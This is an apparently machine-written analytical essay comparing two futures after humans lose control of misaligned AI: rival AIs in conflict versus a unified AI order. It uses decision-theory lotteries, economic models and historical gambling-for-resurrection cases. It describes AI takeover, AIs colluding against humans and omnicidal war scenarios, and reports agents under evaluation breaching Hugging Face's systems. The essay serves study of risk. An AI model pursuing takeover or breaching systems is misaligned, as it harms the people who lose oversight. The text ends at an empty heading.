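# Whether humanity should prefer a high-variance conflict world to a stable unified AI order

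## The choice and its possible outcomes

Many AI safety researchers worry that humanity could lose control of AI systems that are more capable than people and would pursue their own goals. Fewer have written about what would happen next. The systems might fight one another, which could kill everyone or give humans a chance to regain some influence. Or they might unite in a lasting order that lets humans live but gives them no say. Deciding which future humanity should prefer is a problem of choice under risk, because conflict could have results ranging from terrible to very good, while the results of unity would all be about equally poor.

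### Two futures after the loss of control

In a conflict world, several powerful AI systems each run their own data centres, power plants, factories and weapons. Their goals differ, and none is strong enough to eliminate the others. They break into one another's computers, sabotage one another's power supplies and sometimes fight openly. People live on the territory of one system or another. These people may be useful to the systems as labour or allies, and they are exposed to whatever weapons the systems use.

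In a unified AI order there is no war. One system, or a group of systems that have settled their differences, decides how to use the planet and the space beyond it. People may still farm, trade and raise children, and daily life might look familiar, but no vote, strike or uprising can ever change what the AI does.

In both futures, powerful AI systems exist, are misaligned (they pursue goals that their makers and humanity at large would not endorse), and are beyond human command. Researchers usually call this last condition "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". According to the report, AI systems at the time showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control, and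 experts disagreed widely about how likely it was.

Events since then have made the assumption less remote. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined the incident for the United Nations in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. People stopped the incident, and the Panel does not predict a severe loss of control. The comparison between conflict and unity assumes a much later point, when nobody can stop the systems. Someone who thinks the world will probably never reach that point can still ask which future would be worse.

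The usual name for a unified order is "singleton", a term supplied by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine could all qualify. A singleton could contain many agents with different goals, and it could form without a conqueror, for instance if all sufficiently advanced agents came to hold the same values or follow one self-enforcing code.

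In a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call a future unipolar if one superintelligence shapes it and multipolar if several do, whether by cooperating or competing. They count systems, whereas Bostrom asks who has the final decision. Five AI systems bound by an unbreakable treaty are therefore multipolar by their definition but a singleton by Bostrom's. The treaty probably matters more to humans than the number of systems, because it removes a rivalry they might have exploited. So this case belongs with the unified AI order, and "conflict world" covers only multipolar futures in which AI systems fight or seriously threaten one another. A third possibility is a lasting standoff, in which rivals hold each other in check for centuries without fighting or settling.

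Some AI researchers use "conflict" more loosely. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses it for any failure to cooperate among agents whose goals partly differ, which would include a trade deal that falls through. It distinguishes conflict from miscoordination, where agents share a goal but still get in each other's way. Better communication and reasoning should reduce miscoordination, but conflict and collusion may get worse as AI systems become more capable. We therefore can't predict from greater intelligence alone whether the systems would end up fighting or uniting.

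### Four outcomes

Humans should judge the choice by how they themselves end up, and four outcomes are enough to show the main disagreements. Each outcome needs a value, on a scale where extinction is worth 0 and recovery is worth 100.

Recovery means that humans regain real influence over their future. The definition of loss of control leaves some room for this, because control that is extremely hard to regain is not gone for good. Rivalry between AIs might make it easier to regain. In *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation that compares worlds with one dominant AI and with many, Wu (2022) suggests that humans "may even regain some of their power" among competing systems. An AI busy with its rivals might leave people alone long enough for them to build up strength, and one system might block another's attempt to exterminate humans if it expected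 the extermination to help its rival. Wu does not estimate how likely these outcomes are.

Bleak survival, which gets a value of 2, means that humans live on, permanently without influence and far below what was possible. The economist Thompson (2025) gives the most concrete picture of it in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, which models a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare. It benefits from something that humans produce (zinc, in the model), and humans can neither punish it nor flee. In every period it can trade with them, tax them or take everything. It never trades, because it gains more by taxing. If it takes everything, it gains a large amount S once, but only a small amount s in each later period, because people who have lost everything have little reason to keep producing. If it taxes, it gains a middling amount T every period.

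Which is better for the AI depends on its patience. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight it puts on a gain one period later relative to the same gain now. Taxing forever is worth T/(1 − δ), and taking everything is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The left side is the discounted loss of future output and the right side is the extra gain from seizing everything today. If S is 10, T is 6 and s is 2, the AI taxes whenever δ is at least one half. Thompson expects a digital system with no natural lifespan to be patient and concludes that it would behave as a "rational autocrat".

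In the model, humans survive but make no choices, and they receive whatever the AI's policy leaves them. This result depends on human work being worth having. Thompson defends that assumption with comparative advantage, arguing that even an AI that is better at everything may prefer to leave the zinc to humans and spend its own computing power on harder problems. The argument holds only as long as people produce more than the AI could get by using their land, energy and materials in other ways. If machines could use those resources better, the AI would have no reason to keep the humans it taxes, so a unified order could also end in extinction.

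Extinction needs little explanation. Humans might die as bystanders in a war between AI systems, or because one system removed them as an obstacle.

The last outcome is a future with so much suffering that extinction would have been better. It gets a value of −100. In Wu's worst case, AI systems enslave humans and treat them cruelly, which Wu thinks could happen under one AI or many. Thompson's reasoning also extends to enslavement, with a "rational slave-owner" in place of the autocrat. Not every enslaved life is worse than no life, so some of these futures would count as very bleak survival.

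Bleak survival differs from extinction, but both can be existential catastrophes, a term that covers human extinction and the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) similarly states that if control cannot be regained, the result need not be extinction and could range from dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity, fixed indefinitely. Neither extinction nor such a bleak survival would therefore be a success under maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe.

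The value of 2 for bleak survival is contestable. It implies that moving from extinction to bleak survival is worth only a fiftieth as much as moving from extinction to recovery. Someone who thinks mainly of humanity's long-term potential might accept that, but someone more concerned with the people alive at the time would set the value much higher, since those people would presumably much rather go on living under an autocrat than die.

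### Two illustrative lotteries

In decision theory, a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Suppose the unified AI order is certain to lead to bleak survival, and conflict leads to the lottery in the table.

| Outcome | Value | Probability under unity | Probability under conflict | Value × probability under conflict |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Recovery | 100 | 0% | 5% | 5.00 |
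| Bleak survival | 2 | 100% | 54% | 1.08 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0% | 40% | 0.00 |
| Worse than extinction | −100 | 0% | 1% | −1.00 |

These numbers are invented only to show the structure of the choice. It is hard to say whether anyone could replace them with real estimates from history, models or expert judgement. Treating bleak survival under unity as certain is also a simplification, because Thompson's result depends heavily on the value of human labour.

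The expected value of a lottery is the sum of the values of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For the unified order that is 1 × 2 = 2. For conflict it is

(0.05 × 100) + (0.54 × 2) + (0.40 × 0) + (0.01 × −100) = 5.08.

So a person who goes by expected value alone would choose conflict. In 54% of cases, conflict leaves humans exactly where the unified order would have put them. In 41%, it leaves them worse off, almost always dead. Only the remaining 5% bring any improvement, and without those 5 points from recovery, the expected value of conflict would be 0.08.

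Conflict also has the higher variance, meaning that its possible outcomes lie further from their average. The standard deviation, which measures this spread in the same units as the values, is zero for the unified order and about 24 for conflict. For someone who maximises expected value, higher variance is not in itself a reason for or against an option, though it might draw bold people to conflict and cautious people to unity.

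An expected-value maximiser chooses by the average outcome, however widely the outcomes vary. If the chance of recovery under conflict falls from 5% to 1.92%, and the chance of extinction rises from 40% to 43.08%, the expected value of conflict drops to 2, the same as that of unity. The spread is still large, with a standard deviation of about 17, yet the maximiser is now indifferent between this gamble and the guaranteed bleak survival that unity offers. If the chance of recovery falls to 1%, with the difference again added to extinction, the maximiser chooses unity. Many people would refuse the gamble even when the averages are equal, but their reason would be an aversion to risk, which expected value leaves out.

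### Three positions

Some writers prefer rivalry. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively judge that multipolar outcomes are "safer in expectation" for humanity, and Wu reaches a similar conclusion. Applying either view to a conflict world needs care. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein rely partly on the hope that some of the AI systems will share human values, which the assumption of misalignment rules out. They also concede that persistent warfare among AI systems could make a single AI safer. Their other argument, that a weak party can sometimes gain influence by joining a coalition, still applies. In terms of the lotteries, preferring rivalry makes sense only if the chance of recovery is large enough to outweigh the added danger.

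*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay that argues for moving away from a single dominant AI, says that people often propose the extreme unipolar scenario partly because they perceive it as safer. Bostrom writes that one advantage of a singleton is that it could avoid arms races, which might otherwise end in enormous destruction or extinction. But he offers this only as one reason to favour a singleton "of a good type", and he also lists disadvantages, chiefly that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. Anyone who defends unity among misaligned systems has to make the harder claim that even a bad singleton is better for humans than a war between several bad AI systems.

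On the third position, the difference hardly matters to humans, because rivals who hate each other can still make deals at the expense of someone weaker. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* illustrates this with a pre-industrial tribe whose land attracts two hostile colonial powers. The tribe offers to help one power against the other, but the two powers talk to each other far more often and easily than either talks to the tribe. The second power learns of the scheme and makes the first a better offer than the tribe could, and they cut the tribe out. If AI systems would treat humans the same way, the 5% chance of recovery in the conflict lottery is much too high, and humans would be little better off with rival AIs than with a unified AI order.

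## The case for rivalry among AIs

Much of the case for rivalry rests on a short argument in *The Polarity Problem*, a paper that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein wrote during a 2023 fellowship and marked as a draft. The argument concerns the average outcome, so accepting it doesn't require a willingness to take risks. No journal version seems to exist. The Center for AI Safety's *Cameron Kirk-Giannini* page, which covers work from the fellowship, lists a journal for another paper the two wrote together but none for this one. A later article by Goldstein (2025) addresses a different subject, war between AI and humanity. The draft's tentative judgement therefore still stands in its original form.

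### One AI or five

Suppose each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that it shares humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others and runs the future, there is a 10% chance that it is aligned. If a large population of AIs survives, about 10% of them will be aligned, because the proportion in a large group tends to match that probability. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humans are more likely to survive in the large population, where some AIs would almost certainly advocate for them.

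Aligned AIs hold a tenth of the power on average in both cases. With a single AI the share is all or nothing, and with many it is close to a tenth every time. In this example rivalry is the low-variance option, the reverse of the two lotteries in the previous section. Whether it is better depends on how much humans gain from a small share of power. If a tenth of the power brings a tenth of the benefit, the two cases are equally good. Rivalry is better if the first tenth is worth more than the last, which is plausible, since keeping humans alive and fed would take very little of a superintelligent economy's output. It is worse if the majority crushes the aligned minority.

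A large population is a generous assumption, so it helps to try the experiment with five AIs whose chances are independent.

| Aligned AIs among the five | Probability |
|---|---:|
| None | 59.0% |
| One | 32.8% |
| Two | 7.3% |
| Three or more | 0.9% |

If each of five AIs independently has a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, compared with 10% for a single AI. But the chance that most of the five are aligned is below 1%. If the majority always gets its way, humans are more than ten times as likely to do well under one AI as under five. The higher chance of having at least one aligned AI helps humans only if one or two aligned AIs can achieve something while outnumbered.

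The case for rivalry also depends on the AIs failing independently. If five companies train on much the same data and use the same alignment technique, a flaw in the technique will affect all five systems. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the AIs share one outcome, all aligned or all misaligned, and that otherwise their outcomes are independent. The chance of at least one aligned AI drops from 41% to 25%. With a 90% chance of a shared outcome it is 13%, and if the AIs always succeed or fail together it is 10%, the same as with a single AI. Systems that go wrong in the same way might also have the same goals, which may leave little rivalry for humans to exploit.

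Building more varied AIs would make their failures less alike, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that one method of alignment might not work on all of them. Variety could still be worthwhile. If it cut each AI's chance of being aligned from 10% to 5% but made the five AIs' outcomes independent, the chance that at least one was aligned would be 23%. Variety would stop helping on this measure only if each AI's chance fell to about 2%. By contrast, adding more AI projects makes it harder for humanity to agree never to build such systems, or to detect and disable them in time, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein do not claim that more projects would make humans safer overall.

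### What one aligned AI could secure

On the scale from the previous section, suppose a world run by a single aligned AI is worth 100, the same as recovery, and any world without an aligned AI is bleak survival, worth 2. A single AI with a 10% chance of being aligned then has an expected value of (0.1 × 100) + (0.9 × 2) = 11.8. Five AIs, each with an independent 10% chance, match that if the worlds with at least one aligned AI are worth about 26 on average. In those worlds, an average of about 24% of the AIs are aligned, so rivalry is better if the aligned AIs secure more than roughly their proportionate share of what a sole aligned AI could provide.

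An AI that cares about people might be able to protect them from rivals that don't, because what humans need most takes few resources to provide. It could offer those rivals energy or computing power in exchange for a protected territory for people, and they might accept. But a rival could also exploit the AI's concern for people by threatening them.

*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Beren Millidge, 2026) compares a singleton ("monotheism") with a long period in which many AIs have roughly equal power ("polytheism"). One advantage of polytheism is that if the first powerful AI turns out badly, humans can learn from it and align the next one better. Millidge doubts that the alignment researchers of 2015 could have aligned GPT-4 without first seeing systems like it, yet a few years of trial and error produced methods that worked reasonably well. This is a good reason to want many AIs while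 humans are still building and correcting them, but humans may no longer be doing either after a loss of control.

Millidge also compares rogue AIs to criminals, whom a mostly cooperative society can contain. The comparison works only if attack is not much easier than defence and enough of the AIs are aligned, probably more than one in five.

A lone aligned AI would also have to keep up with its rivals. Millidge takes seriously the worry that competition erodes alignment, since an AI that spends part of its effort on helping people has less left for expansion. Even a small handicap builds up over time. Suppose five AIs start out equal, four grow by 10% a year, and the aligned one grows by 9% because it looks after humans. After a century, without any fighting, its share of the total has fallen from 20% to about 9%. It could stop helping people to keep pace, but then humans would lose their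 advocate anyway. Millidge does not decide whether many AIs would be better for humans than one.

### When none of the AIs is aligned

In a conflict world the 41% becomes zero, and the case for rivalry has to manage without an advocate.

If the AIs don't value human life, anyone who thinks rivalry would help needs to explain how, because it isn't obvious. If one AI would turn the planet into something useless to people, five AIs that divided it up might turn it into five such things. Constant friction between them could produce a world that is bad for humans in a more complicated way just as easily as it could produce a healthier world or stop the AIs from pursuing their goals to extremes, which are the benefits people sometimes hope for.

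Some writers argue that rival AIs would hold one another accountable. The science fiction author David Brin (2026) wants AIs of many types, different enough to check one another and prevent any "monoliths". He thinks the AIs might choose this themselves, after looking at an apparently empty universe and concluding that civilisations which concentrate power tend to stagnate. An essay published by Imagining the Digital Future (2026) compares the idea to competition between lawyers, businesses or scientists. The comparison leaves out why such competition is useful to the public. Rival lawyers, for example, serve clients, and courts can punish them for cheating. AIs beyond human command would have reason to punish harm to themselves, but not necessarily harm to people.

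A more promising idea is that humans could have something the rivals want. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make a coalition argument of this kind, modeled on small states. A weak party's influence depends on how evenly matched the others are. Suppose that two blocs of AIs hold 49% and 48% of all military power, and humans hold 3%. Whichever bloc the humans join becomes the stronger, so both have a reason to make them an offer. If the blocs hold 60% and 37%, the larger bloc remains stronger whichever side the humans join.

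Millidge expects something like the even match, citing multiplayer strategy games such as *Civilization*. Players in these games gang up on whoever is ahead and usually end up in two coalitions of almost equal strength, permanently at war. A reader commenting on *Multipolar AI is Underrated* draws the hopeful conclusion that humans who could never defeat a superintelligence might still decide which of two wins.

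The 3% is the doubtful figure in this example. A small state has the same kinds of soldiers and ships as a large one, only fewer. Humans might have nothing comparable to the AIs' weapons, and their share of military power could keep shrinking as those weapons improve. If that share fell to a thousandth of a percent, the blocs would have to be almost exactly equal in power for either to need human help.

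Humans may be worth more as producers than as soldiers. In a version of the model in which several AIs each control a territory, Thompson shows how people could benefit from being able to leave. If the local AI seizes everything, they move part of their production to a rival's territory, which permanently lowers the local AI's income. A patient AI therefore "skims", taking little enough that people stay. The condition is the same as for the taxing monopolist, δ(S − s) ≥ S − T, except that s is now the income left after people have fled. With S = 10 and T = 6 as before, suppose flight reduces s from 2 to 1. The AI then holds back if δ is at least about 0.44, compared with 0.5 for the monopolist.

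Being able to leave helps people most when the local AI is impatient. An impatient monopolist takes everything from them in every period, but if they can move to a rival, they lose everything only once and then live under an AI that takes less. Thompson assumes that such a milder rival exists, perhaps because it needs less of what humans produce. The protection also disappears if the AIs collude or people cannot leave.

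This is the best answer to how rivalry could help when no AI cares about people, but the benefit is modest. Humans who pay a lower tax to an AI they cannot vote out are still much closer to bleak survival than to recovery.

### What war would change

Even this modest benefit depends on the AIs having secure control of their territories, because an AI that expects to lose its territory has less reason to look after the people there. Suppose an AI's δ is 0.8, above the threshold of 0.44, but in each period it has a 50% chance of losing the territory to a rival. Income one period ahead is then worth only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 of the same income today. This is below the threshold, so the AI takes everything now.

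Thompson also considers a more extreme case where many AIs have only a weak hold on what humans produce and each gets a single chance to take it. People could respond by producing only enough to live on. A fairly patient AI would then pay for goods in advance, since it cannot steal what does not exist yet. Thompson still ranks this case below life under a secure monopolist. In the model, several AIs are therefore better than one when their borders are stable, but worse when they are fighting for control of the same people.

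Fighting might start easily, because each additional AI is another possible aggressor. If each of five AIs has a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that all five are aligned is one in 100,000. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) conjectures that a single AI that sees a benefit in taking over could set off an arms race or a confrontation that draws in the rest, even if most would prefer peace. The paper offers no proof, but the same thing can happen among states.

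Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that persistent warfare could make a single AI safer. War is a yearly risk, while a single AI is a one-time risk, and even a small yearly risk eventually adds up to more than a large one-time risk. Suppose each AI independently has a 10% chance of being aligned, and humans survive if at least one is. They then have a 10% chance of surviving with a single AI and a 41% chance with five. But if rivalry among the five also brings a 1% chance each year of a war that kills everyone, its advantage disappears after about 140 years. If the yearly risk is 5%, the advantage disappears in less than 28 years.

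A lot depends on whether the war would end, and the paper's assumptions support different answers. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model how a leading AI might try to disable its rivals. They assume that the AIs do not bargain their way out of conflict, because each has reasons to mislead the others about its strength and none can trust the others to keep a deal. Such AIs seem likely to fight. But they also assume that an AI which completes its defences is safe from all later attacks, so the fighting could give way to an armed standoff. That would probably be the best form of rivalry for humans, because the AIs would have secure territories but would still be competing. If the AIs could trust one another enough to bargain, war would be less likely, but they would also need human allies less.

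## The case for gambling when the likely future is bleak

A conflict world could appeal to humans even if it didn't improve their average prospects. Someone who is going to lose anyway can gain from a risky move because they have little left to lose. A football team that is a goal down in the last minute may send its goalkeeper forward, even though the other side could easily score into the empty net, because losing by two is no worse than losing by one. Social scientists call this "gambling for resurrection" and have studied it mostly in governments losing wars and banks close to failure. The argument for a conflict world is that a unified AI order would leave humans with so little that they should risk a war among the machines instead.

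### Leaders who prolong losing wars

Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, trace the problem to voters' limited information. A head of government usually knows much more than the public about whether a foreign war is wise, so voters keep or dismiss the leader according to how the war turns out. This deters reckless wars, but voters will sometimes dismiss a leader who made the best possible decision and was unlucky. It also gives leaders a reason to prolong wars they are losing. If peace on the present terms means dismissal, the leader continues a war that well-informed voters would end.

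Suppose peace now would leave a country 10 units worse off and end its leader's career. Fighting on has a 10% chance of a victory that leaves the country 20 units better off and a 90% chance of a defeat that leaves it 40 units worse off. For the country, fighting on has an expected value of −34, compared with −10 for peace. But a leader who cares only about staying in office does better by fighting on, because it gives a 10% chance of staying and peace gives none.

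Voters can follow a sensible rule that has the side effect of encouraging leaders to gamble. The economist Myerson (2021) writes in *Game Theory and the First World War* that Downs and Rocke showed such incentives can serve voters best when voters know less than their leaders.

The political scientists Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, get similar behaviour without any hidden information. In their model everyone knows how the war is going, and the leader has no taste for danger. The outcome of the dispute is a number x between 0 and 1, the share of the stakes that the leader's country obtains. The leader answers to n people, each of whom supports the leader with a probability s(x) that rises steadily with x. The leader stays in office if at least half of them do, and cares about nothing else. An outcome is therefore worth exactly the chance of keeping office that comes with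 it:

u(x) = P(V ≥ n/2),

where V is the number of supporters, a binomial random variable with n trials and success probability s(x).

This chance follows an S-shaped curve as x increases. It stays near zero while the outcome is poor, climbs steeply around the point where half the people are supportive, and flattens out near one. A leader gains from risk on the lower part of the curve and avoids it on the upper part.

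Suppose each of 200 people supports a leader with probability s(x) = x, where x is the outcome the leader delivers, and the leader needs a majority to stay in office. A leader who is certain to deliver 0.4 has less than a 1% chance of staying. A risky strategy with equal chances of 0.2 and 0.6 has the same average outcome but raises that chance to about 50%, because 0.6 is almost always enough. A strategy that yields 0.6 two times out of three and 0 otherwise also averages 0.4, and it raises the chance to about two thirds. Goemans and Fey show that the best gamble for a losing leader has one outcome just good enough to keep office and another that is a total defeat. Total defeat leaves the leader no worse off than a moderate defeat, since either would mean dismissal.

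The winning side can sometimes prevent the gamble by offering better terms. In the model, the winner makes this concession when the war matters more to its own supporters than to the loser's. If the war matters more to the loser's supporters, the losing leader needs such a large concession that the winner would rather face the gamble. By the same logic, humans who could credibly threaten to set AI systems against one another might win better treatment for not doing so, provided that the systems had to give up little to offer it.

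### Germany's decision in 1917

Goemans and Fey apply the model to Germany's decision in January 1917 to wage unrestricted submarine warfare, which meant sinking neutral ships as well as enemy ones.

By the end of 1916 German politicians and generals agreed that the country could not hold out much longer. They feared that a modest peace would destroy them. They had refused to share power with the working class, whose Socialist party had become the largest in parliament before the war. Instead they planned to reward the population with annexed land and money from defeated enemies. Without those rewards they expected higher taxes, unrest and perhaps revolution. British leaders were under less pressure, because they could reward their people by extending the vote, as they did in 1918. In December 1916 the new British prime minister, David Lloyd George, demanded full reparation and lasting guarantees,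 terms that British leaders knew Germany would refuse.

The submarines might sink enough shipping to force Britain to negotiate, but would probably also bring the United States into the war. Germany's chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had long opposed the campaign as an all-or-nothing gamble. When he asked what position Germany would be in if the admirals were wrong, the Admiralty asked what position he expected it to be in by autumn if it didn't make proper use of the submarines. On 8 January Field Marshal Hindenburg wrote, "We count upon war with America." Germany's leaders approved the campaign the next day, and on 2 April President Wilson asked Congress to declare war. Germany lost, and its monarchy fell in November 1918.

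The Admiralty's answer is good evidence for the model, because the Admiralty defended the campaign by pointing to how bad the alternative was. But this is a single case, which Goemans and Fey picked for its importance, and other explanations also fit it. Myerson discusses two. The economic historian Roger Ransom blames overconfidence in the submarines, which would mean that Germany's leaders thought they were making a good bet. Scott Wolford, who wrote a game theory textbook about the war, suggests that they may have expected the United States to enter the war whatever Germany did, to protect its loans to Britain and France. In that case the campaign put much less at risk. Goemans and Fey had already rejected the idea that America would enter anyway, partly because Wilson had just won re-election on a promise to stay out.

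They also think Germany's war can be read as a series of ever larger gambles, from the attack on Verdun in 1916 to the offensives of 1918. After the first of the 1918 offensives failed, the army launched four more. A leader who loses one gamble and still faces dismissal has the same reason to try another.

### Owners who cannot lose more than they put in

Limited liability, the rule that a company's owners don't have to pay its debts themselves, creates a similar incentive in business. If the company's assets are worth A and it owes D, the owners' stake is worth A − D, or zero if D is greater than A.

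Suppose a company owes 100 and has assets worth 90. If it closes now, the lenders get 90 and the owners get nothing. If the owners instead put everything into a venture with equal chances of turning the assets into 130 or 30, the average value of the assets falls to 80. But the owners now get 30 half the time, or 15 on average, while the lenders' average falls from 90 to 65. Of the 25 the lenders lose on average, 15 goes to the owners and 10 is destroyed.

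Lenders who see this coming will refuse to lend or will demand protection, but people with insured bank deposits have little reason to worry. Duke University's *How Important Is Moral Hazard For Distressed Banks?* (2020) compares deposit insurance to a put option, the right to sell something at a fixed price. The more risk the bank takes, the more valuable the option is to it.

Granja, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Book Value Risk Management of Banks*, suspect that some American banks gambled in this way in 2022, when interest rates rose quickly and bonds lost value. At the end of 2021, Silicon Valley Bank had hedged about 12% of its securities against rising rates. A year later, shortly before it failed, it had hedged only 0.4%. Shareholders would have gained if rates had fallen, and part of the loss could fall on the government's deposit insurer if rates kept rising. The motive is hard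 to establish, though. According to a Hoover Institution summary of earlier work by some of the same economists, selling hedges also let banks record accounting profits.

Even reckless behaviour at a failing firm may not be a gamble. In *Looting* (1993), Akerlof and Romer argue that gambling cannot explain much of what happened at American savings and loan associations in the 1980s. Owners who hoped to make a profit would have kept proper records and checked loan applications, but many did neither. Akerlof and Romer think these owners were paying themselves more than their firms were worth and leaving the debts to the government.

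Most troubled banks may become more careful. *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* covers 1985–1994 and 2005–2014, two periods that included financial crises. In both, distressed banks reduced their risks by slowing their growth, issuing shares and cutting dividends. Regulation changed a great deal between the two periods, but the banks reduced their debts to a similar extent in each, so regulation alone probably doesn't explain their caution. Perhaps the managers had more to lose than the owners in the example, because they had jobs and reputations to protect.

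### What a wider spread does

The leader and the owners each have a threshold to cross, and how far they fall short hardly matters to them. A simple model shows how this affects the value of risk.

In a simple model, each possible future has a score for how well it turns out for humans. They recover if the score is above 0, go extinct if it is below −5, and survive in bleak conditions if it is in between. The score follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of σ. The chance of recovery is then 1 − Φ(2/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

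| Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of recovery (above 0) | Chance of extinction (below −5) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −2 | 1 | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| −2 | 2 | 15.9% | 6.7% |
| −2 | 4 | 30.9% | 22.7% |
| −4 | 2 | 2.3% | 30.9% |
| +2 | 1 | 97.7% | below 0.1% |
| +2 | 2 | 84.1% | below 0.1% |

With a mean of −2, doubling the standard deviation from 1 to 2 makes recovery about seven times as likely, although the average future is no better. The chance of extinction grows about fiftyfold, but it starts so low that it stays below the chance of recovery. The gamble can therefore be sensible for people who expect to lose. If the mean is +2 instead, humans are already likely to recover, and the same gamble can be foolish because a wider spread only makes failure more likely.

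The benefit disappears if the gamble also lowers the average. A war among AI systems would destroy things people need, such as farmland and power stations. If it doubled the spread but lowered the average from −2 to −4, the chance of recovery would be 2.3%, the same as without the war, and the chance of extinction would be 31%.

A wider spread also helps only if some of the outcomes lie above the threshold. Suppose a war leaves humans with a score of −1 four times out of five and −6 otherwise. The mean is −2 and the standard deviation is 2, the same as in the second row of the table. But humans never recover, and they go extinct 20% of the time. A conflict world might look like this if rival AIs would always make deals at humanity's expense.

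### Whether humanity is in the gambler's position

In the political and financial examples, the gamble is good for the gambler and bad for the people who bear the losses. Downs and Rocke describe wars that well-informed voters would stop, and the owners of the failing company gain only because their lenders pay. Humanity's position is closer to that of the citizens and lenders, because nobody else exists to absorb its losses. Using these cases to defend a conflict world treats humanity as if it were the leader or the owners.

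A gamble can make sense for someone who bears the whole loss. A patient who will otherwise die within days can reasonably accept an operation that kills nine in ten patients. The same operation would be a terrible choice for someone with a chronic illness and decades left to live. Even the dying patient might refuse it if failure could mean months of agony.

Humans under a unified AI order could be more like the chronic patient, if there is real worth in a life of farming, trading and raising children under an AI's rule. A conflict world might also include futures worse than extinction, in which case even someone who saw no worth in bleak survival would have something to lose. Goemans and Fey raise a similar point about their model. A leader who loses power after a total defeat may suffer a far worse fate than one who loses it after a moderate defeat, which would give the leader a reason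 not to gamble.

### How much extinction risk a chance of recovery can justify

Let R be the value of recovery, B the value of bleak survival and W the value of the worse outcome that the gamble risks. The gamble brings recovery with probability p, the worse outcome with probability q, and otherwise bleak survival. It has a higher expected value than guaranteed bleak survival when

p(R − B) > q(B − W).

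If bleak survival is worth no more than the worst outcome, B equals W and the right side is zero, so any chance of recovery, however small, justifies the gamble. This is the pure form of gambling for resurrection, and its great attraction is that nobody has to know the odds. When B is higher than W, the odds matter. The table values recovery at 100 and shows the largest added risk of the worst outcome that a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of recovery can justify.

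| Value of bleak survival | Value of the worse outcome | Largest justified risk per point of recovery |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | No limit |
| 2 | 0 | 49 points |
| 20 | 0 | 4 points |
| 50 | 0 | 1 point |
| 2 | −100 | About 1 point |

The argument for gambling is therefore very strong when bleak survival is worth almost nothing and extinction is the worst possible result. If either condition fails, the choice becomes an ordinary comparison of expected values, and desperation alone no longer justifies gambling. Risk-averse people would want better odds than those in the table.

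The invented conflict lottery from the first section beats the unified order only if bleak survival is worth less than about 9. The bell curve is much more favourable to gambling. Doubling its standard deviation from 1 to 2 raises the chance of recovery by about 14 percentage points and the chance of extinction by fewer than 7, which is worthwhile if bleak survival is worth less than about 67. But a bell curve is symmetrical, and there is no reason to expect the outcomes of a war between AI systems to be. It is much easier to see how such a war could kill people than how it could return them to power.

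The people who make the decision may also have less to lose than humanity as a whole. A government that expects a unified AI order to strip it of all power might value life under that order far less than its citizens do. People too old or ill to expect many years of it might also value it less. If either group chose conflict, it would risk the lives of children who could have lived for decades under an AI's rule, and the existence of everyone who might have been born later.

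## The case for a unified AI order

People might live for a long time under an AI that ignores them. They would find it much harder to live through a war between several such AIs, because the fighting could ruin farmland, water supplies and the climate even if none of them targeted people. The case for unity rests on this difference and on the claim that an AI without rivals could keep humans alive using very few of its resources, while one fighting for its existence might not be able to risk even a short delay to protect them.

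### Bystanders in a war between machines

Human armies need food, water and workers at home, so even a ruthless government has reasons to protect some farms and cities. AI systems that run their own factories would not have these needs.

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, describe how such a war might escalate beyond control. In one scenario, states use fleets of drones to defend their borders and write their red lines into the software. One violation triggers an automatic counterattack, which crosses a more serious red line on the other side and triggers a larger counterattack. Leaders who want to stop look weak to their voters. A country's machines keep fighting as its people die out, and the war eventually kills almost everyone.

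Humans start that war, and the drones carry out policies that humans wrote. AIs with their own goals might avoid such a crude escalation. But if they did fight, neither side would have a suffering population to give it a reason to make peace. The more rogue AIs there are, the more likely it is that at least one would benefit from killing people on a huge scale, for example with a pandemic.

People could also starve without a war. In another of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, robots become the main producers and consumers, and solar panels bring in more money than crops. Machines take over the farmland and release pollution that is harmless to them but poisonous to people. A single AI could do the same, so defenders of unity need to explain why it wouldn't.

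### What it costs to spare people

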